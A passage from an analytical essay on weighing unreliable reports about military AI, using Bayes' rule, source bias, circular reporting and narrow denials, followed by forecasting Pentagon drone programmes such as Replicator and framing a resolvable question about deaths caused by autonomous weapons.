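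Outsiders should therefore treat the grades as notes to themselves and write a reason beside each. "D3, because the company oversold its last two drones, though a rival makes something similar" is much more useful than "D3" alone.

Neither grade measures how strongly a report supports a further conclusion. A report that a drone carried an Nvidia processor may deserve a B1 and still be weak evidence that the drone chose its own target.

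### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a formula for changing a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11. The rule is:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false

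In Zlotnick's example, an analyst learns that a country has moved troops to its border. If she thinks such a move is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it isn't, the ratio of the two likelihoods is 2, so she doubles the odds of war. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however dramatic the evidence, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. She converts odds to a probability by dividing them by one plus the odds.

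The rule makes an analyst imagine first that the claim is true and then that it is false, so she has less reason to defend her previous opinion. It also lets her judge each piece of evidence separately and combine her judgements by arithmetic. Zlotnick cites psychological research that seemed to show that people are better at judging single items than at drawing a conclusion from all of them at once. He concedes that the arithmetic can't correct a bad judgement about a single item.

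The NATO number already reflects how well a report fits everything else the reader knows, so it is not a likelihood ratio, and if she uses it as one she may count the same doubt twice. If she starts with a probability of 10 percent because autonomous drones are rare, she shouldn't also give a report a low ratio because it describes one. The ratio should depend on what the source could see, what the speaker stood to gain, and how often similar sources make such claims when the claims are false.

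### A worked example

Every figure in this example is invented. A reader is assessing the claim that soldiers have a version of a certain drone that can select its own targets. The reader starts by giving the claim a 10 percent chance of being true, perhaps because about one in ten drones with similar advertising has turned out to have this ability.

| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
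|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 0.11 | 10% |
| The maker's brochure calls the drone autonomous | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 0.20 | 17% |
| Wreckage contains a suitable processor | 90% | 40% | 2.25 | 0.45 | 31% |
| An official makes a statement against interest | 30% | 5% | 6 | 2.7 | 73% |
| Three newspapers repeat the brochure | | | 1 | 2.7 | 73% |

The brochure is weak evidence because companies use "autonomous" loosely. The processor is only slightly stronger evidence, because many drones without this ability also carry one.

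The official works for the government that owns the drone and has promised not to field such weapons. He tells a parliamentary committee that soldiers have a version that picks its own targets. Officials would seldom admit this even if it were true, so the table gives the admission a probability of only 30 percent in that case. It is still strong evidence, because officials would say it much more rarely if it were false. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, not on how high either one is.

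The newspaper articles add no evidence beyond the brochure, because once it exists, reporters are as likely to repeat it if the drone is piloted as if it is autonomous. A reader who treated each of the three articles as independent evidence as strong as the brochure would multiply the odds by 1.8 three more times and finish at 94 percent.

### How far the answer depends on judgement

Other reasonable inputs give very different answers.

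| Change to the example | Final probability |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Start at 2% | 33% |
| Start at 30% | 91% |
| Give the brochure a ratio of 1 | 60% |
| Give the official a ratio of 2, because he may have meant lock-on | 47% |
| Be cautious throughout: start at 5%, with ratios of 1.2, 1.5 and 3 | 22% |
| Be generous throughout: start at 20%, with ratios of 2.5, 3 and 10 | 95% |

Two careful people could therefore look at the same evidence and arrive at 22 and 95 percent. They can use the calculation to see where they disagree, though it won't settle their argument. Here the official's statement affects the answer most, so they should find the transcript and read the question he was answering before studying the brochure further.

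The example also simplifies by multiplying the ratios, which is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent. This means that whether the reader assumes the claim is true or false, one piece doesn't make another more likely. The brochure and the processor probably aren't independent. Zlotnick explains that this problem often comes from a catch-all alternative. Here, "the drone doesn't select its own targets" covers both drones with lock-on and drones with no vision software at all.

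Suppose that half of the drones that don't select their own targets have lock-on. If 70 percent of these lock-on drones and 10 percent of the others carry a suitable processor, the average is the 40 percent used in the example. If companies describe 80 percent of the lock-on drones and 20 percent of the others as autonomous, the average is the 50 percent used for the brochure. Among the drones in this group with such a brochure, 80 percent therefore have lock-on, and 58 percent carry the processor. Once the reader has seen the brochure, the processor's ratio is about 1.55 instead of 2.25, and the final answer falls from 73 to 65 percent.

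This also means the same evidence can become weaker over time. As armies fit lock-on to more of their drones, a processor in the wreckage is less useful for distinguishing a drone that selects its own targets from one that doesn't. A ratio of 2.25 used in 2023 may no longer hold.

### Circular reporting

Circular reporting happens when several reports look independent but rest on one source. Sometimes the source ends up citing its own claim, as when a company tells a trade website that its drone is autonomous, a newspaper quotes the website, and the company's next brochure quotes the newspaper. Marketers who do this on purpose call it "trading up the chain".

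Professionals make this mistake too. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US intelligence held more than 100 reports from one informant, code-named Curveball, and later retracted them. The NATO scale doesn't prevent the mistake if officers misread its top grade for information, "confirmed by other sources". Samet asked what that grade should mean when a few sources confirm each other by repeating the same highly improbable story. In the drone example, the brochure's claim doesn't earn the top grade, a 1, from appearing in three newspapers, because none of them has confirmed it.

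Unnamed sources make the problem harder, because readers can't tell whether two newspapers spoke to the same person. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a source has a 30 percent chance of giving a certain account if it is true and a 10 percent chance if it is false. One such report has a ratio of 3, and two from different people have a ratio of 9. If there is an even chance that both newspapers used the same person, the ratio is about 3.5, well below the midpoint of 6. Two people will rarely give the same false account independently, so if the account is false, the two reports probably came from one person. Even a moderate suspicion of a shared source should therefore remove most of the value of the second report.

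A later report adds evidence if it includes a new observation, even if the rest of it repeats the brochure. For example, the reporter may have photographed the processor, interviewed a different crew or obtained the test log. The reader should assign a ratio only to the new part.

### Denials that are narrower than they sound

A useful test of a denial is to assume that every word of it is true and ask how much of the original claim could still be true as well. Several common phrases leave a lot of room:

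- "We are not using it" allows past use, and perhaps trials.
- "The software does not select targets autonomously" allows it to rank them for officers who approve each one in seconds.
- "We have found no evidence" may mean that nobody looked, or that nobody kept the records.
- "Our rules require human approval" describes the rules and not what soldiers do.
- "We have no contract with the military" allows sales through another company.

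Some of the replies about the Kargu-2 in Libya were of this kind, since they described how an operator is supposed to launch an attack. In an older example, from the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders publicly said that their growing military aid to Cuba was only for defense. They described the aid's purpose but did not list the weapons, and a government can call almost any missile defensive. Zlotnick adds that such assurances go out of date. Governments change their minds, so a statement about policy in July is weaker evidence about policy in October, and statements about software go out of date even faster.

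How much a denial should change a reader's mind depends on how much likelier it would be if the claim were false than if it were true. Suppose a defence ministry would deny the drone claim 95 percent of the time if it were false and 80 percent of the time if it were true. Its denial then has a ratio of 0.84, which lowers the probability of the claim only from 73 percent to 69. A denial that outsiders can check deserves much more weight. If the ministry let foreign engineers read the drone's code and they found no search function, the ratio might be one-sixth, allowing for the chance that officials had supplied a doctored copy. That would return the probability to 31 percent, cancelling the effect of the official's statement.

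A narrow denial can even make a claim slightly more probable. If a reporter asks whether software chose the target and a spokesperson answers only that "a commander authorised the mission", the reader may wonder why the spokesperson didn't say no. This is weak evidence, because lawyers often write these answers and spokespersons may avoid saying more than they know.

Promises and bans need separate treatment because they can change the facts. A government is more likely to ban an autonomous mode if its engineers have built one, so a ban is some evidence that the mode exists. But the ban also makes soldiers less likely to use it. Zlotnick describes the same difficulty with President Kennedy's public warnings against missiles in Cuba, which Kennedy meant as a deterrent. Instead of estimating how probable the announcement would be under each hypothesis, Zlotnick advises asking what the odds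 would be after the announcement if they had been even before it.

### When silence is evidence

Silence is strong evidence against a claim only if someone would probably have spoken had the claim been true. Suppose soldiers have used the drone for a year, the enemy has captured dozens, and the enemy's engineers routinely publish what they find. If the drone could select its own targets, there might be a 70 percent chance that the engineers would have said so by now. If it couldn't, assume for simplicity that they would never have said it could. Their silence then has a ratio of 0.3 and lowers the probability that the drone can select its own targets from 73 to 45 percent. If the drone had reached the front only last week, the chance that they would already have reported this ability might be 10 percent. The ratio would then be 0.9, and the probability would fall only to 71 percent.

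Before drawing a conclusion from silence, a reader should ask who would have known, whether they were free to speak and whether they had a reason to. US civilian-harm assessments fail this test, so their silence about AI supports no conclusion. Elsewhere, secrecy laws, censors and the removal of the Pentagon's public test reports make silence weaker evidence.

An omission is more informative when the source usually discloses that kind of information. If a company publishes independent test results for five of its six drones, the sixth probably did badly or was never independently tested. A company that publishes no test results may just be secretive.

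### Which way each kind of source tends to err

The table below shows the likely direction of error for each kind of source. "Over" means a reader who takes the source at face value will probably believe too much, and "under" means too little. The entries are judgements rather than measurements, and they draw on cases such as the Patriot missile, Google's work on Maven and the Chinese army's procurement requests.

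| Source | Existence | Use | Accuracy | Autonomy | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials whose forces own the system | Over to deter, under if it is secret | Over after a success, under after civilian deaths | Over | Over in speeches, under where policy forbids it | Over for victories, under for errors |
| Vendors | Over: prototypes pass for products | Over | Over | Over in marketing, under after a scandal | Over for victories, under for errors |
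| Officials of a rival or enemy | Over | Over | Either way | Over | Over for civilian deaths |
| Contracts and budgets | Over: a request isn't a product | Over: a purchase isn't use | Over: a requirement isn't a result | Over: a requirement isn't a result | No evidence |
| Test reports | Little bias | No evidence | Over: a test range is easier than a war | Little bias if testers saw the controls | No evidence |
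| Insiders | Little bias | Over: unusual episodes make people talk | Under from critics, over from proud builders | Over: lax review can sound like none | Over: they know their own part best |
| Open-source investigators | Under: secret systems leave few traces | Under | Under: mistakes attract more attention than correct decisions | Either way | Under: software leaves no mark on a ruin |
| Press | Over | Over | Over: test conditions drop out | Over | Over |

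A claim that follows the speaker's usual bias should get a likelihood ratio close to 1. A statement against the speaker's interest should get a higher ratio, as long as the speaker was in a position to know. A speaker's bias can reverse when their motives change, as Google's did after 2018.

Readers should allow for bias only once. In the drone example, the brochure's ratio of 1.8 already allows for exaggeration by companies, so lowering the final answer because "this is partly marketing" would count the same bias twice.

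### Do numbers give false precision?

Many analysts object to putting numbers on judgements like these. A probability of 73 percent looks like a measurement, although someone made up every input. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) quotes a leading intelligence textbook's question about what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, beyond greater conviction. It also quotes the US National Intelligence Council, which said in 2007 that it avoided numerical ratings because they "would imply more rigor than we intend".

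Describing a probability in words hides the uncertainty without reducing it. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30 percent, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant that the odds were favourable, and he authorised the Bay of Pigs invasion. Zlotnick argues that analysts who use words disagree just as much as those who use numbers, but their disagreement is harder to see.

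Friedman and colleagues tested the objection on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made about world events between 2011 and 2015. They rounded each numerical forecast to a coarser one, as if the forecaster had been limited to a few standard phrases, and compared both with what happened. The coarser forecasts were consistently less accurate, even when rounded to the seven categories that US intelligence analysts use. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that worries about false precision can be legitimate, but that coarse categories discard the most information from the best forecasters' estimates.

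This is good evidence that people can make finer distinctions than "likely" and "unlikely". It is weaker support for the drone calculation, because the forecasters answered questions that judges could later settle, such as who would win an election, and gave overall probabilities instead of likelihood ratios. The method has also had mixed results in intelligence work. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, an account of three such projects, describes the most complex one, on the Middle East, as the least satisfying.

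The best answer to the objection is to round the result and publish it with its inputs. "About 70 percent, but under 50 if the official meant lock-on" shows how much depends on one remark and gives critics something definite to dispute. The difference between 70 and 73 percent isn't worth defending, but the difference between 20 and 70 percent matters, and "possibly autonomous" could mean either 20 or 70.

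## Forecasting from unreliable accounts

Forecasters have to give dates as well as probabilities, and doubtful reports can mislead them about dates. They may trust an announced schedule, mistake the first public report of a weapon's use for its first use, or grow so sceptical that they miss real progress.

### Replicator's promise

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced the Replicator initiative, which aimed to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. She said the Pentagon would field "attritable autonomous systems at scale of multiple thousands" within 18 to 24 months (Greenwalt, 2023). "Attritable" means cheap enough to lose. That October Greenwalt, a military analyst, warned Congress in *DOD's Replicator Program* that the Pentagon's buying system could rarely work that fast.

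Officials kept sounding confident. Hicks said in August 2024 that Replicator was "on track", according to Air University. That December, Aditi Kumar of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which ran Replicator, said "We're in good shape", according to *Replicator ‘on Track’ to Field Thousands of Cheap Drones Within Months* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Defense Secretary Hegseth testified in June 2025 that Replicator had "made enormous strides", Responsible Statecraft reported.

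The Pentagon kept the running total secret, so outsiders couldn't check any of this. They could have if they had known the total and the target. For example, if troops had received 300 systems by December 2024 and the target was 2,000, factories would have had to deliver more than 200 a month for the next eight months.

T.S. Allen directed the first part of Replicator until early summer 2025. In Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), the transcript of a public discussion that August, he says his team had delivered "hundreds of drones" by the time he left and put thousands more on contract. He calls this "sort of mission accomplished", although Hicks had promised to field thousands.

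### The dispute over the count

Much of the published evidence for "hundreds" goes back to Allen. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) attributes the figure to one former defence official and links to the Brookings event. Responsible Statecraft and The Washington Times (2025) both cited the Research Service. But DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025) reports that several current and former officials also suggested hundreds.

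The exact target is classified too, and some executives at companies with Replicator contracts told The Washington Times they never learned it. Allen left before the deadline, while companies were still building drones, so the August total was probably higher than his count. Replicator almost certainly missed its goal, but the public doesn't know by how much.

The newspaper's sources also disagreed about the cause, variously blaming slow contracting, DIU's preference for new firms that had only prototypes, wildfires in California, and the Trump administration's lack of interest in a Biden-era project. Any one of these problems could have delayed deliveries, so a forecaster can learn from the disagreement without settling it. If a plan depends on five independent steps and each has an 85 percent chance of success, the whole plan has only a 44 percent chance. Officials can therefore be sincere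 when they express confidence in each step, even if the schedule as a whole will probably fail.

### What came after Replicator

In late 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the group had $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026, and that the administration requested $54.6 billion for 2027. All but about $1 billion of the request depended on a separate budget bill that might not pass.

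Deliveries did increase in 2026, partly through a different effort, the Drone Dominance Program. By June the program had accepted its first batch of small drones and shipped nearly 2,000 more, according to *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II* (Edwards, 2026). In August, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reported that parts shortages had since slowed the companies down. The Pentagon still planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of the program's second competition (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). In July, the official in charge of building up the industry conceded that American output was still a fraction of Ukraine's, according to *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output* (Reuters,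 2026).

In November the Pentagon announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 drones and counter-drone systems to Central Command that year. More than 24,000 were for defence against drones, and the rest included about 1,300 one-way attack drones and 100 uncrewed boats and submarines (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*, 2026).

The Pentagon may now have done what Hicks promised, depending on what counts as autonomous. Unless the figures overlap, the small drones and the deliveries to Central Command together exceed 3,000, which would mean the Pentagon kept the promise about a year late. But pilots normally steer the small drones by video, and without those drones the published total is about 1,400. Either way, a forecaster who had concluded from Replicator that the Pentagon couldn't buy drones in large numbers would have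 been badly wrong about 2026.

### How long weapons programmes take

An announced date is easier to judge against the record of similar projects. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) examines 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programmes. Forty-three of the major programmes had reached initial operational capability, which usually means some units have the system and can operate and maintain it. They took an average of 11 years from their start. Another 17 that hadn't yet done so were expected to take more than 12.

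These figures measure the whole length of a programme, not how late it was. A headline in Army Times (2026) wrongly reported the length as a delay, putting the programmes 12 years behind schedule.

The expected times are probably too short. GAO's average leaves out six programmes that had not set a new date. Eight others had postponed tests or production decisions that had to come before the system was ready, and GAO doubted that they could meet their planned dates. When a programme postpones intermediate steps but keeps its final date, a forecaster should assume that the final date will slip too.

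For a cheap drone, the Pentagon's faster route, which is supposed to take five years, is a closer comparison than GAO's eleven-year figure, which comes from a list made up largely of ships, aircraft, missiles and satellites. Of 40 programmes that entered the faster route between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technology, and GAO found that such programmes struggled to produce anything troops could use. The F-15EX fighter started with mature technology and reached full production within five years. Replicator included both mature and immature products. The Switchblade 600 loitering munition was already in use in Ukraine, while some other firms had only prototypes, so forecasters should have given the Switchblade a much better chance of arriving on time.

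### Software and self-declared deadlines

Software can arrive much faster than hardware. Allen said that Ukrainians updated their drones' software in days or weeks, while the Pentagon typically took months or years. Maven's team once retrained its models overnight. But these were updates to software already in use. The Pentagon's new control system for GPS satellites, largely a software project, had been in development for 13 years and had cost more than $7 billion when the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling it in late 2025. A forecaster should therefore ask what else has to change along with the software. A drone update may need only a new file, whereas a platform that has to work with dozens of older systems can take as long to develop as a ship.

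Organisations can also meet a deadline by declaring that they have met it. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be established by 1 October 2027 (Vincent (2026), *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). According to an internal memo of 30 November, the command will reach initial operational capability by the same date, and Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass the necessary law (Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

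The delays GAO reported are a poor guide here, because the officials who set the deadline will also decide whether they have met it. An 80 percent chance that they declare success on time seems reasonable. Congress is much less likely to have created the full command by then, so a forecast has to specify which of the two events it covers. An early test is whether the Pentagon sends the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, as planned in the memo.

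### Kott and Perconti's study of old forecasts

Long-range forecasts of military technology have, by at least one measure, a better record than Replicator might suggest. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) took 81 predictions for around 2020 from 1990s works, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. One was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets.

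Ten senior Army scientists and engineers used public information to score the predictions from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). Each judged only subjects they knew, and every prediction got at least four assessments. A prediction counted as entirely true if, in any country, a complete system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. When the assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view, giving extra weight to the best-informed assessors.

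The average score was 0.76. Predictions about sensing, computing, electronic warfare and command averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Kott and Perconti weren't sure why, but they cite one possible explanation from an earlier study, that computers had been improving steadily for decades, so forecasters could extend the trend. This is mildly encouraging for forecasts about military AI.

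A system that appeared in 2005 counted as a success for 2020, so the score of 0.76 doesn't show that forecasters got the dates right. Fye and colleagues, in a study that Kott and Perconti cite, required the technology to arrive within 30 percent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. For a forecast made in 1996 about 2020, that means between about 2013 and 2027. Of the forecasts they assessed that looked 11 or more years ahead, only 14 percent passed. The difference in scoring rules is important, but it may not explain the whole gap, because the two studies used different forecasts.

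The scoring was generous in other ways. A prediction could pass even if no army had widely adopted the system or found it useful. Some predictions were very easy, such as one from about 1999 that computers would be widely used on the battlefield. Kott and Perconti left out vague predictions and removed the forecasters' caveats. They also didn't count important technologies that the forecasters had failed to predict, which Kott and Perconti acknowledge is a serious gap. But because they published in 2018, their assessors had to judge the predictions two years early, which could have lowered the score slightly.

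A third measure in the study, 89 percent, is weaker still. It is the share of predictions that pointed to a promising area with active research funding, and an army can keep an area active by funding it.

The study therefore gives more reason to believe that a predicted technology will exist somewhere than that it will arrive on time or change a war. Overly sceptical forecasters mistakenly treat a missed date as evidence that the technology won't arrive. Lock-on for drones made no measurable difference in Ukraine in early 2024, for instance, but by August 2026 both armies were using it at scale.

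### First use and first report

Forecasters also need to allow for events that have already happened in secret. The public learned important details of Maven's use in Somalia about eight years late. Kokhanovskyy described the Chasiv Yar test about two years after it supposedly took place, but the press reported the Zaporizhzhia petrol station attack as an AI strike within weeks. Allen expects the full unclassified history of Replicator to come "many years from now".

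An average of the known delays would be too short, because it includes only secrets that have come out. In 2026 nobody can observe a ten-year delay for something that happened in 2020. First reports can also be wrong, as may have happened in 2021 when newspapers reported that a Kargu-2 had attacked on its own.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60 percent chance that some army has already used a certain kind of weapon, and a 40 percent chance that the public would know by now if it had. In 100 such cases, an army would have used the weapon in 60, and the public would know about 24 of those. If she has seen no report, she can rule out those 24. That leaves 36 cases of hidden use and 40 of no use, so by Bayes' rule the probability of a hidden use is 36 out of 76, or 47 percent. A forecaster who assumed that no report meant no use would have put it at zero.

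### Rewriting a question about autonomous weapons

Two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about the answer to "Will an autonomous weapon kill someone by 2028?" The Harpy selects which radar to attack, so the answer may have been yes for decades. "By 2028" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. "Will" suggests that the event hasn't happened yet, and the question doesn't specify who would judge the answer. It also doesn't separate a death from proof of that death, so forecasters need to split it into two questions.

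Will anyone have died by 31 December 2028 in an attack in which a weapon's image-recognition software chose the particular person, vehicle or structure it struck, without anyone marking or approving that target?

The confirmation question is whether at least two of three judges will find, by 31 March 2029, that evidence published by 31 December 2028 establishes such a death.

The first question includes past deaths and the deaths of bystanders. It excludes mines, weapons that home in on radar signals, and drones that lock on to a target their pilot marked. A drone that picks one fuel tank at a petrol station counts, even if people chose the station. The Zaporizhzhia attack doesn't count, because the drone hit a wall before reaching a tank.

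The judges could be a weapons engineer, an open-source investigator and a specialist in the laws of war. The organisers should name them before anyone makes a forecast, and none should work for a drone company or a government at war. Either of two kinds of evidence would be enough:

- A laboratory outside the countries at war publishes its examination of the weapon. It must have a flight log showing that the software chose the target, or readable code together with evidence that nobody was sending commands. Images, medical records or named witnesses must also link the death to that strike.
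- The government that launched the weapon officially states that the weapon chose its own target and killed someone.

A company's video, an anonymous official or a processor in the wreckage would not be enough proof. Kott and Perconti's scoring rule is a useful model because it also accepted any one of several listed kinds of proof. But their assessors only had to establish that a technology existed somewhere, which is much easier to learn from public sources than what one drone did on one flight.

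The probabilities below are rough judgements as of December 2026.

| Estimate | Probability |
|---|---|
| The Chasiv Yar test killed someone as described | 50% |
| A Russian drone has killed someone by striking a target its software chose | 60% |
| At least one of these has happened | 80% |
| If neither has, such a death occurs by the end of 2028 | 75% |
| **The event happens by the end of 2028** | **95%** |
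| If it happens, a laboratory's findings satisfy the judges | 25% |
| If it happens, the government responsible admits it | 10% |
| **The judges confirm it** | **About 30%** |

The chance that both accounts are wrong is 50 percent of 40 percent, or 20 percent, which leaves an 80 percent chance that at least one is right. This treats the accounts as independent, which is reasonable because they concern different armies. The 80 percent may be too low because it leaves out other, unreported uses. The 75 percent reflects Ukraine's statement that it is already testing weapons that select their own targets.

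The laboratory's 25 percent is the product of three estimates. There may be a 60 percent chance that someone recovers readable software or a log from a fatal strike, a 60 percent chance that they let outsiders examine it and publish in time, and a 70 percent chance that the results convince the judges. The chance that at least one of the two kinds of evidence appears is then about 33 percent, or about 31 percent after multiplying by 95 percent.

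A sceptic might give the Chasiv Yar story only 20 percent and the Russian case 30 percent. The probability of the event would then fall from 95 to 86 percent, but the probability of confirmation would fall only from 31 to 28 percent. Confirmation depends much more on whether Ukraine gives captured computers to outside laboratories, so an announcement that it had done so should greatly change the forecast for confirmation.

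If the judges answer no in 2029, many people will probably report that no autonomous weapon has killed anyone. On these estimates, though, the judges' answer should lower the probability that one has killed someone by only two percentage points, from 95 percent to 93 percent.
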